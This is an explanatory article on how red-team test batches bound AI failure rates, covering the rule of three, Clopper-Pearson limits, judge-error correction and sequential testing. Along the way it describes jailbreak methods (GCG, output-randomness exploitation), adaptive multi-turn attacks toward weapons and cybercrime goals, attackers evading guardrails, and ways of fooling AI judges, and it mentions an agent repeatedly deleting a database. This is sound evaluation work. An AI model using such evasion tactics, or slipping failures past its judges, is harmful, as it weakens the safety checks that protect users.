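# Probabilistic guarantees on AI failure rates from red-team samples

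## What a finite batch of tests can say about a failure rate

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The term goes back to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the Soviet side, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Computer security specialists adopted it, and AI developers took it from them. An AI red team usually writes or generates prompts meant to elicit something the system should refuse to provide, such as instructions for making a poison, and records how often the prompts succeed. Developers then cite the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Statisticians worked out long ago how much evidence a given number of tests provides in the simplest cases.

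Suppose a red team sends 300 prompts to a chatbot and gets 300 acceptable answers. These results can support an upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate, but they can't show that it is perfectly safe, since the 301st prompt might fail. If the prompts were drawn at random from a source the testers can describe, the team can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails on at most 1% of prompts from that source. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the minimum for this claim at 299 prompts, all without a failure.

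### Trials, failure rates and random draws

A trial is the unit the testers count. In the example it is one prompt with its answer, but it can be larger. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) counts whole conversations, and a conversation fails if any of the model's replies reveals the dangerous information. The batch is the n trials the testers run, of which k fail. In the example, n = 300 and k = 0.

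The failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in the failure that the testers defined. A distribution is a rule for producing trials at random, such as "pick one of last month's user requests, each with the same chance". Without such a rule, p is undefined. The testers observe only k/n, the share of failures in the batch, and p can be well above zero even when k/n = 0.

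Kaur argues that p depends on the model, how testers try to provoke it, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling method, and that changing any of the last four changes p even when the model stays the same. Kaur therefore objects to the common practice of speaking of p as if it belonged to the model alone. The bound covers only the test distribution, from which the testers drew their trials. The deployment distribution, from which inputs come in real use, may look nothing like it.

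The result of a trial depends on chance in both the choice of prompt and the model's output. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted options, so the same prompt can produce a refusal many times and then a harmful answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and study only the randomness of the output. In one example, they sampled answers to a single prompt at two values of temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

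Most standard bounds require trials that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that no trial influences another and that every trial comes from the same source under the same conditions, as with tosses of one coin. For language models, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) assumes that separate calls, each starting from an empty context (the text that the model has in view), behave as independent draws from a fixed distribution of outputs. That assumption is reasonable for repeated calls with one prompt, but it doesn't cover how the prompts were chosen. If a red teamer writes 30 prompts and then nine paraphrases of each, the resulting 300 prompts are far from 300 independent trials.

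Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which holds when reordering the trials, including future ones, does not change their joint probability. Suppose testers draw 300 prompts at random from a file of 1,000, without replacement. The draws are not independent, because each failing prompt drawn leaves one fewer in the file, but they are exchangeable, because every order is equally likely. Exchangeability is enough for some guarantees about the next trial, but the usual bounds on p require i.i.d. trials.

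### Two probabilities in one sentence

The claim about the chatbot has the same form as all guarantees of this kind: with confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most ε. The tolerance ε is the claimed upper limit on the failure rate. The confidence parameter β is the largest allowed probability that the testers draw an unlucky batch and state a false bound. For the chatbot, ε is 1% and β is 5%. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) uses the same form for a learned controller that flies a drone in simulated races: with confidence at least 1 − β, an unseen case breaks the safety constraint with probability at most ε.

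ε concerns the next trial, while β concerns the batch the testers have already drawn, which could have come out differently. A chatbot that fails on 2% of prompts will still get through 300 of them without a failure in about two of every thousand batches, and testers who draw one of those batches will state a false bound. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) calls these the "bad" extractions, and β caps their probability. At a failure rate of 0.5%, more than one in five batches of 300 would contain no failures, which is why the testers can claim a bound of 1% but not 0.5%.

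Raising the confidence also takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the tolerance. Smith and colleagues point out that the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so a β of 0.001 requires relatively few more. To raise the confidence in the chatbot from 95% to 99.9% at the same 1% tolerance, the red team would need 688 clean trials instead of 299. To keep 95% confidence and cut the tolerance to 0.1%, it would need 2,995.

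### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

"95% confidence" describes how reliably the tester's method produces correct bounds. Many readers will take it to mean a 95% chance that this particular chatbot fails at most 1% of the time, but the chatbot either meets that bound or does not. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934), who devised the standard interval for such problems, defined confidence as the percentage of repeated samples in which the statement made from the sample is correct. A tester who spends a career computing 95% bounds from properly drawn batches will state a false one at most 5% of the time.

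An invented example shows how much the two readings can differ. An evaluator tests 1,000 chatbots with 300 prompts each. Of these, 990 are bad chatbots that fail on 1.5% of prompts, and 10 are good ones that fail on 0.01%. About 11 of the bad chatbots will pass all 300 prompts, as will nearly all of the good ones. For each chatbot that passes every prompt, the evaluator states that p is at most 1%. Only about 11 of the evaluator's 1,000 statements are false, because a bad chatbot that fails even once gets a looser bound, which covers 1.5%. The method's error rate is therefore well within its guarantee. Yet slightly more than half of the chatbots that passed every prompt have a failure rate above 1%. If 990 chatbots had been good and 10 bad, nearly all of those that passed every prompt would have been good.

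The tests and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, and only the mix of chatbots differs. Calculating a probability of safety therefore requires stating how likely good and bad systems were before the test, which statisticians call a prior. Kaur calculates the odds that a system is bad after the test by multiplying the prior odds by the probability that a bad system would produce the test result, divided by the probability that a good one would. In the invented case, a clean batch multiplies the odds by about 0.011, which takes them from 99 to 1 down to roughly 1.1 to 1.

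There is no neutral prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that when a study has recorded no events, different "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance, can lead to conflicting advice. It argues for putting all the available information into the prior, but for a new AI system people will disagree about what that information is. This seems a good reason to report the confidence bound, which needs no prior, provided that nobody quotes it as the probability that the system is safe.

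### Three questions about the same chatbot

A batch of random trials gives direct evidence of how often a system fails on average over the test distribution. It gives much less evidence about whether any failing input exists or whether a determined attacker will find one. For example, a chatbot may fail on fewer than 1% of the prompts in the test distribution even though some prompt makes it explain how to build a bomb, and a patient attacker may find that prompt in an afternoon.

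One reproducible failure shows that a system can fail, but no number of passes shows that it cannot unless testers try every possible input, and there are far too many to try. Wang and colleagues consider a benchmark of 20 conversations with five queries each. Freely recombining those 100 queries gives up to 100⁵, or ten billion, conversations, of which the benchmark tests 20. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) likewise says that red teaming in general can prove that a weakness exists but does not guarantee that none does. Kaur makes the point in terms of odds. When failures are rare, a system that can produce the harmful output is almost as likely to pass every test in a batch as one that cannot. A clean batch of any size therefore barely changes the odds between the two.

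For language models, a harmful answer nearly always exists. Nazeri and colleagues observe that because the output is random, the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt can be extremely small but is rarely exactly zero. Wang and colleagues assume that a large enough space of conversations contains a catastrophic answer from any model. They conclude that the existence of such answers is useless for comparing models, and measure their probability instead. This is sensible for ranking models, but it doesn't show how much harm the rare failures would do.

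Attackers choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random, and they keep what works and try again. A failure rate of one in 10,000 answers is little protection against someone whose script sends 50,000 requests overnight. Attackers also adapt to defences. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study a guardrail, a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. Once it blocks openly malicious requests, attackers rewrite them as hypothetical or academic questions, which shifts the distribution of prompts. A failure rate measured before the shift applies only to the earlier distribution.

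Testers can build some of this behaviour into the distribution. In one of the distributions that Wang and colleagues sample, the next query tends to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and to back off after a refusal. Each conversation is one trial, and p is the success rate of an attacker who follows that script. Across their distributions, Wang and colleagues found lower bounds as high as 70% for the worst model, and a real attacker could do at least as well by copying the script that produced that bound. A low upper bound would not cap a real attacker's success rate, because a real attacker could use a better script.

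### Where the methods come from

Clopper and Pearson published their interval in 1934, with charts for reading off the limits. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave medicine a shortcut for the case of zero failures in n trials, an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Scenario theory arose separately in control engineering, where a designer may want a controller that copes with infinitely many possible conditions. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, showed that a design fitted to a random sample of the conditions will fail on only a small share of the rest, and Campi and Garatti sharpened the bound two years later. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe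 the designer as settling for robustness against the large majority of situations rather than all of them.

Researchers have recently applied both lines of work to language models. Nazeri and colleagues apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to the answers to one prompt, and Wang and colleagues compute 95% confidence intervals for whole conversations. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, includes specifications that use 1,000 random samples, some of them three-turn conversations, and a Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence. Zhu and Han use scenario theory for a guardrail that they fit to sampled prompts and refit as the attackers respond.

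## Defining the failure, the trial and the judge

Before running a batch, testers need to decide what counts as a failure, what one trial is, where the inputs come from, how many responses to sample for each input and who labels the results. If they decide afterwards, they can pick the definition that makes the system look best, which would invalidate the stated confidence.

### What counts as a failure, and on which inputs

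In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to each of 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. An AI judge labelled 83.1% of the responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as full compliance. The failure rate is 5.9% if only full compliance counts as a failure, and about 17% if partial answers count too.

The choice of inputs makes an even bigger difference here. Copyright-related requests made up 112 of the 876 prompts, and Larsen reports a compliance rate of 45.9% on them, which accounts for nearly all of the overall 5.9%. A tester interested only in weapons and hacking would have left these requests out and found almost no full compliance from the same model.

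Some prompts in published test sets are labelled harmful but are not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

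The definition of failure also has to specify how to count answers that comply with a harmful request but are useless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers could count malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because they were assessing whether the model had complied. This rule suits a test of refusals, but it overstates how often the system gives a criminal working help.

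### One prompt or a population of prompts

Because a language model's output is random, each prompt has its own probability r of producing a failure. If one trial is a single response to a randomly drawn prompt, the failure rate p is the average of r over the test distribution. If the testers instead sample K responses to each prompt and count the prompt as failed when any response fails, they estimate the average of 1 − (1 − r)^K, which can be much larger than p.

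Take an invented chatbot that never fails on 90% of prompts and fails 10% of the time on each of the others. All of these figures describe it correctly:

| What the testers count | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One response to a random prompt | 1% |
| A random prompt, with at least one failure in 5 responses | 4.1% |
| A random prompt, with at least one failure in 50 responses | 9.9% |
| One response to one of the risky prompts | 10% |

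A second chatbot could always fail on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Its first three rates would all be 1%. Testers who sample one response per prompt can't tell the two chatbots apart, though the first is far more likely to fail for a user who keeps pressing "regenerate".

In real models, some prompts fail nearly every time and others only occasionally. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, put about 225 prompts to four models, three times each, at temperature zero. 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. With up to 100 responses per prompt, many prompts that had looked safe failed intermittently, and failure rates differed by as much as a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples systematically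 underestimates the risk. Taking few samples per prompt does underestimate how many prompts can fail, but one response to each of many randomly drawn prompts still gives an estimate of p that is correct on average.

One response is a less reliable guide to a particular prompt. Larsen sampled 20 responses per prompt across four temperatures. In each of the four models, between 18% and 28% of prompts had responses with different verdicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

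A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next word. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from one run to the next, and that the verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Responses vary because the computer processes requests in groups, and a change in the grouping alters the order of the arithmetic. That can change which word the model picks at one point, after which the rest of the answer diverges.

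The number of responses per prompt should depend on what testers want to measure. To estimate p, they do better to test new prompts than to repeat old ones, since responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. To measure the risk of one especially dangerous request, they should repeat that request, as Nazeri and colleagues did. A single trial should include all 50 attempts if the concern is a user who retries 50 times, and the whole campaign if the concern is an attacker who learns from each answer.

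### Four prompts out of 328

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2, a document describing the model and its test results, shows what happens when the numerator and denominator of a failure rate count different things. According to Kaur, the card reports that on four of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

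But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could contain 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the batch. According to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which narrows the range only slightly. Kaur concludes that nobody can recover the per-response rate from the card, and argues that a deployment claim needs this rate because users receive responses rather than prompts. The per-prompt rate is more relevant, though, for an attacker willing to send the same prompt five times.

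In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures, published between 2023 and May 2025 by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. None gave the information about correlation between trials that readers would need to interpret the rate. Trials have since grown longer. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A failure rate per session, judged by an AI, is very different from Claude 2's four prompts in 328, also from Anthropic.

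### When attack success rates are comparable

Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves according to the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing these rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its quantity.

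Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One, called GCG, adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. The other, Generation Exploitation, keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the output's randomness. The reported success rates on a Llama 2 model were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. However, GCG had only one response per prompt, while Generation Exploitation had 392 and needed only one of them to succeed. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

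They also sampled 50 responses to each of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, without any jailbreak, from the smallest Llama 2 chat model at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best jailbreak on that model, though with a different judge.

Even with the same prompts and number of attempts, a comparison of two systems can mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which both systems truly fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss failures in the first system and raise false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude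 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments on small models that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

These objections apply most directly to rankings. Testers can bound one system's failure rate under a definition they have stated even if others use a different one, but they still have to account for the judge.

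### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real failure. Let f be its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags an acceptable answer. A trial can end with a flag in two ways. Either it is a real failure and the judge catches it, which has probability sp, or it is an acceptable answer and the judge flags it by mistake, which has probability f(1 − p). The rate of flags that the testers observe in the long run, q, is the sum:

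q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives the true failure rate, provided that s is greater than f:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it directly for a failure rate.

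Suppose the judge catches 80% of real failures and never raises a false alarm, so that s = 0.8, f = 0 and p = q/0.8. A red team with 2,995 clean verdicts can say with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.1%, but its bound on p is 0.125%. To lower the bound on p to 0.1%, it would need a bound of 0.08% on q, which takes 3,744 clean verdicts.

Testers can bring f close to 0 by having people check the outputs the judge flags. If p = 0.1%, s = 0.8 and f = 1%, a batch of 10,000 trials will produce about 108 flags, of which 8 are real failures, and a person can read 108 outputs in a day. If nobody checks the flags, false alarms can only raise q, so dividing an upper bound on q by s still gives a valid, though loose, upper bound on p.

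Missed failures are therefore the more dangerous error in a safety claim. Jailbreak researchers tend to worry more about false alarms, which make attacks look stronger than they are. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* proposes a judging method that splits the verdict into simpler tasks and avoids false positives, even if that means missing some successful attacks. Testers who used it to set an upper bound on the failure rate would need to know how many it misses.

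Testers have to estimate s, usually by running the judge on examples that people have labelled. If the judge flags 16 out of 20 known failures, the estimate is 0.8, but the 95% lower limit is only about 0.60. Using that limit turns the bound of 0.1% on q into 0.17% on p. Since either limit could be wrong, the guaranteed confidence also drops from 95% to 90%. The calculation also assumes that the human labels are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers reviewed 90 of their outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing judges but coarse for a claim about one failure in a thousand.

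*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty about the judge into a test of whether the failure rate is below a threshold. Its safety margin includes a term for s that shrinks as the number of human-confirmed failures grows. In one of its examples, the threshold is 25% and people label 100 outputs, so a system at the threshold would produce about 25 failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 100 random outputs would probably contain none. Lee and colleagues recommend collecting more labelled examples of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty, but when failures are rare, someone must first find examples of them.

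### Failures nobody has seen

Testers whose batch contains no failures have to use failures from weaker models or earlier attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing estimates of s and f across models assumes the judge behaves the same way on each, and that the correction becomes unstable when s is not much larger than f. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good reason to doubt that assumption. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the type of harm, and was on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The study could not measure how many failures its first automated judge missed, because people labelled only the outputs that judge had flagged.

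The sensitivity s is an average over kinds of failure, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a judge catches 80% of familiar failures but none of a new kind, such as instructions written in a cipher it can't read. The new failures never raise q, however common they are. The 2,995 clean verdicts still limit familiar failures to 0.125% of trials, but they put no limit on the new ones. Judges can fail this badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which optimised attacks could make judges label every harmful output as safe.

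The direct remedy is for people to read a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of those outputs are failures, they would have to read 2,995 of them and find no failures, which is as many as they would have to read without a judge.

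## Bounding the failure rate of a fixed system

The simplest bounds apply to a system that the testers froze before drawing the batch. They have to freeze everything that affects the answers, including the model, its standing instructions, any filters and the randomness settings. If the developer later changes one of these, the bound describes only the old version. These bounds also don't apply if the developer tuned the system on the same batch.

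### When every trial passes

A system with failure rate p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the testers will claim that p is at most ε if all n trials pass. The claim is false only if p is above ε, and such a system passes every trial with probability less than (1 − ε)^n. The testers therefore have confidence of at least 1 − β if

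(1 − ε)^n ≤ β

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the number of clean trials they need:

n ≥ ln(1/β)/(−ln(1 − ε))

For 95% confidence and a tolerance of 1%, this is 2.9957/0.01005, or 298.07, so the testers need 299 trials. If they already have n trials without a failure, they can solve for ε instead and get an upper bound of 1 − β^(1/n) on the failure rate.

When ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is very close to ε, and ln(1/0.05) is very close to 3. These approximations give Hanley and Lippman-Hand's shortcut of 3/n, known as the "rule of three". The rule always gives a slightly higher limit than the exact formula, so it is safe to use. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

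| Clean trials | Upper limit, 95% confidence | Upper limit, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.88% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

Kaur calculated the 95% limits for 520 and 2,100 trials because these are the sizes of two public test sets. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, and a Chinese-language subset of SafetyBench has 2,100 multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either set would support the limit for its size if the items were independent random draws. Kaur also calculated that a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would get a perfect score 59.4% of the time with 520 prompts and 12.2% of the time with 2,100.

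### When some trials fail

One failure in 299 trials is enough to lose the 1% bound. The Clopper-Pearson method gives the limit for any number of failures k. For each possible failure rate, it asks how likely a batch with k or fewer failures would be. The upper limit u is the rate at which that probability has fallen to β:

Σ C(n, i) u^i (1 − u)^(n − i) = β, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, only the term (1 − u)^n remains, which gives the zero-failure bound again. Statistical software finds u directly as a quantile of the beta distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the formula in that form to limit the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. Its n is the number of malicious prompts in the batch, since only a malicious prompt can be a missed attack.

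The Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328. If the 328 prompts were independent draws, a true rate of 2% would produce about 6.6 flagged prompts per batch on average, and batches with four or fewer would be quite common. A true rate of 2.77% would produce about nine on average, and only 5% of batches would have four or fewer. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore 2.77%, more than twice the observed 1.2%.

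Testers who expect an occasional failure can plan for it by running a larger batch. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) certifies a system that tracks about 43,700 events in each long input and fails on an input if it misreads even one event. With one failure in 299 inputs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1.58%. To allow one failure and still claim a limit of 1%, the testers need 473 inputs. By the same formula, they need 628 inputs to allow two failures and 773 to allow three.

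The larger batch is often worth the money. A system with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the tolerance, would fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time, and the testers would then have to withhold the 1% claim. If they instead planned 473 trials and allowed one failure, the same system would qualify 92% of the time. A system that fails on just over 1% of trials has at most a 5% chance of qualifying under either plan.

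*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper-Pearson method because it is conservative, meaning that its true confidence is never lower than the stated figure. It is often higher, because failures come in whole numbers. The lowest limit that 300 trials can produce is 0.994%, so the limit is always correct for a system with a failure rate of 0.5%. The common "margin of error" formula, which relies on the bell curve, is much worse for rare failures. After a batch with no failures, it gives a margin of zero, which implies that the system's failure rate is exactly zero.

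### One limit or two

A safety claim needs only an upper limit, so the testers can assign all of β to the risk that this limit is too low. Someone who wants a range for p also needs a lower limit, and usually assigns half of β to each. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided version, in which the upper limit after a clean batch is 1 − (β/2)^(1/n). For 300 clean trials at 95% confidence, this limit is 1.22%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided version, and reaching 1% takes 368 trials instead of 299. Kaur's upper figure of 3.09% for Claude 2 is higher than the one-sided limit of 2.77% because it is also two-sided.

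Neither version is more correct, but testers have to choose one before they see the results. If a team quotes a one-sided upper limit when the system looks safe and a one-sided lower limit when it looks dangerous, each limit can be false 5% of the time, so the team's overall error rate could reach 10%. A published "95% interval" is usually two-sided, and its upper end can serve as a one-sided limit with 97.5% confidence.

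### No model of the system, and no convexity

These calculations don't depend on how the system works, so they apply to a language model, a team of agents or a person answering emails, as long as the trials are i.i.d. Chaudhary and colleagues needed only to send prompts and read the answers, so they could test closed commercial models as well as open ones. Each of their trials was a set of prompts that differed only in the demographic group mentioned, and it passed if a detector found no bias across the answers. Methods that calculate guaranteed limits from a network's internal workings need access to those workings, and for large models they require a lot of computation and give imprecise limits.

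The bounds don't require convexity either. Early results in scenario theory assumed that the designer was solving a convex problem, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. That assumption limits how closely a design can fit chance features of its sample. A frozen system isn't fitted to the sample, so the bounds don't need that limit.

### Stopping when the result looks good

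The confidence level also depends on how the testers decide when to stop. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees one failure and runs another 174, because one failure in 473 trials would also support the 1% claim. Either plan is valid if chosen in advance, but switching between them gives a bad system two chances to pass. If the true rate is just over 1%, the system passes the first stage 5.0% of the time and passes after the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the team's claim has 92.4% confidence rather than 95%.

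More extensions make it worse. If a team recalculated the ordinary 95% limit after every trial and could keep testing indefinitely, the limit would eventually fall below the true failure rate, and the team could stop there. Discarding a batch that contains a failure and starting again has much the same effect, since even a bad system will eventually produce a batch with no failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) therefore requires auditors to fix the number of trials before they see any outcomes, and says that stopping in response to outcomes needs a sequential method.

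But stopping early can save a lot of money. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) considers benchmarks with thousands of questions, where an evaluator wants to check the uncertainty after each answer and stop once it is small enough. A confidence sequence allows this. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, such that the probability that they all contain the true value is at least 1 − β. Because this guarantee covers all the intervals at once, it also applies to the interval at which the evaluator stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

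Betting provides one way to build such a guarantee. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system fails less than 1% of the time. Each clean trial multiplies the gambler's money by 1.005, and each failure multiplies it by 0.505. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

so the game is fair, and at any higher rate the gambler loses on average. In a fair or losing game without borrowing, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The testers can therefore look after every trial, stop when the gambler has $20 and claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

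With these bets, the testers need 601 trials if none fails, and about 138 more for each failure. Bigger bets reach $20 in fewer trials if none fails, but lose more when one does. The biggest bet multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after a clean trial and wipes it out after a failure. The money then reaches $20 after 299 clean trials, so the ordinary zero-failure test is one version of this game. To get an upper limit on the failure rate, rather than test one tolerance, the testers run a separate game for every possible rate. The limit is the highest rate at which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

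A simpler method is to divide β among the looks. A team that plans to look five times can calculate a 99% limit each time, which keeps the total risk of error to at most 5%. It then needs 459 clean trials for the 1% claim. For an unlimited number of looks, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) allows an error probability of 6β/(π²n²) after the nth trial, and these amounts add up to β. This schedule is easy to use, but the 1% claim would take about 1,840 clean trials. Better methods need far fewer. Howard and colleagues found that one of their confidence sequences gave intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample ones, even as the number of observations grew 100,000-fold.

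*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) uses the betting method to decide when to stop testing an AI agent. It bounds the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure the testers have not seen. This probability can only fall as the testers discover more kinds, so Li and colleagues average over games that start at different times. If they used only a game that started when testing did, the many early discoveries would leave the gambler with almost no money.

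Li and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,000 real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. With correct labels, testing stopped after 3,045 sessions on average at a tolerance of 10%. When an AI judge labelled the sessions and people checked only some of them, the number of human labels fell to 896 but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. The bound leaves out failures of known kinds, so an agent that keeps deleting the same database could easily satisfy it. Li and colleagues assume that the developer can fix known problems or plan for them.

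### Testing many kinds of harm

The SafetyBench subset has seven categories of 300 questions each. If a team calculates a separate 95% limit for each category, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 35%. Suppose the true failure rate is just over 1% in all seven. About 30% of the time, at least one category would show no failures by chance, and the team would wrongly report that the category's failure rate is below 1%.

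The remedy is to divide β by the number of categories. With seven categories, each limit gets an error probability of 0.05/7, or about 0.7%. The probability that any of the limits is false is then at most 5%, even if failures in different categories are related. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, splits the allowed error equally between two Clopper-Pearson limits that both have to hold.

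The number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of 1/β, so it rises slowly as β is divided among more categories. With 300 clean trials per category, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.99% to 1.63%. To get back to 1%, the team needs 492 clean trials per category instead of 299. With 100 categories, it would need 757 per category, about two and a half times the original 299, although β is 100 times smaller.

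The team can avoid dividing β if it commits in advance to a single claim, that every category's failure rate is below 1%, and makes that claim only if all seven categories show no failures. To make the claim falsely, the team would have to see no failures in 299 trials of a category with a failure rate of 1% or more, which happens less than 5% of the time. But a single failure in any category leaves the team with nothing to report. Most developers want a figure for each category, which requires dividing β.

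### Certifying whole conversations

Wang and colleagues applied the Clopper-Pearson method to conversations in a framework called C³LLM, which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They took 68 harmful goals from a public test set, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, three language models suggested people or books connected to the goal's subject and wrote five questions about each. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues kept 100 questions per goal, most of them less openly harmful than the goal itself.

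They then linked the questions in a graph. A program turned each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the similarity of every pair. Two questions were linked if their score was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that neighbours were related but not near-copies. A conversation consisted of five questions drawn from the graph without repetition, and Wang and colleagues used four ways of drawing them:

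- **Random questions:** the program picks questions regardless of the links. Before each one, it adds a jailbreak text with probability 20%.
- **Path:** the program picks the last question at random and works backwards from neighbour to neighbour, which gives a conversation on related subjects.
- **Path to a harmful question:** the program builds the path in the same way but picks the last question from those most similar to the harmful goal.
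- **Adaptive:** the program tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal, because it gives neighbours in the preferred direction 2.5 times the weight of the others.

The adaptive method doesn't break the independence assumption, because each trial is a whole conversation that starts afresh. GPT-4o was the judge.

Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations for every combination of goal and method, which makes 13,600 per model, and calculated a two-sided 95% interval for each combination. They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the goals for two of the four methods:

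| Model | Weapons, random | Weapons, adaptive | Cybercrime, random | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
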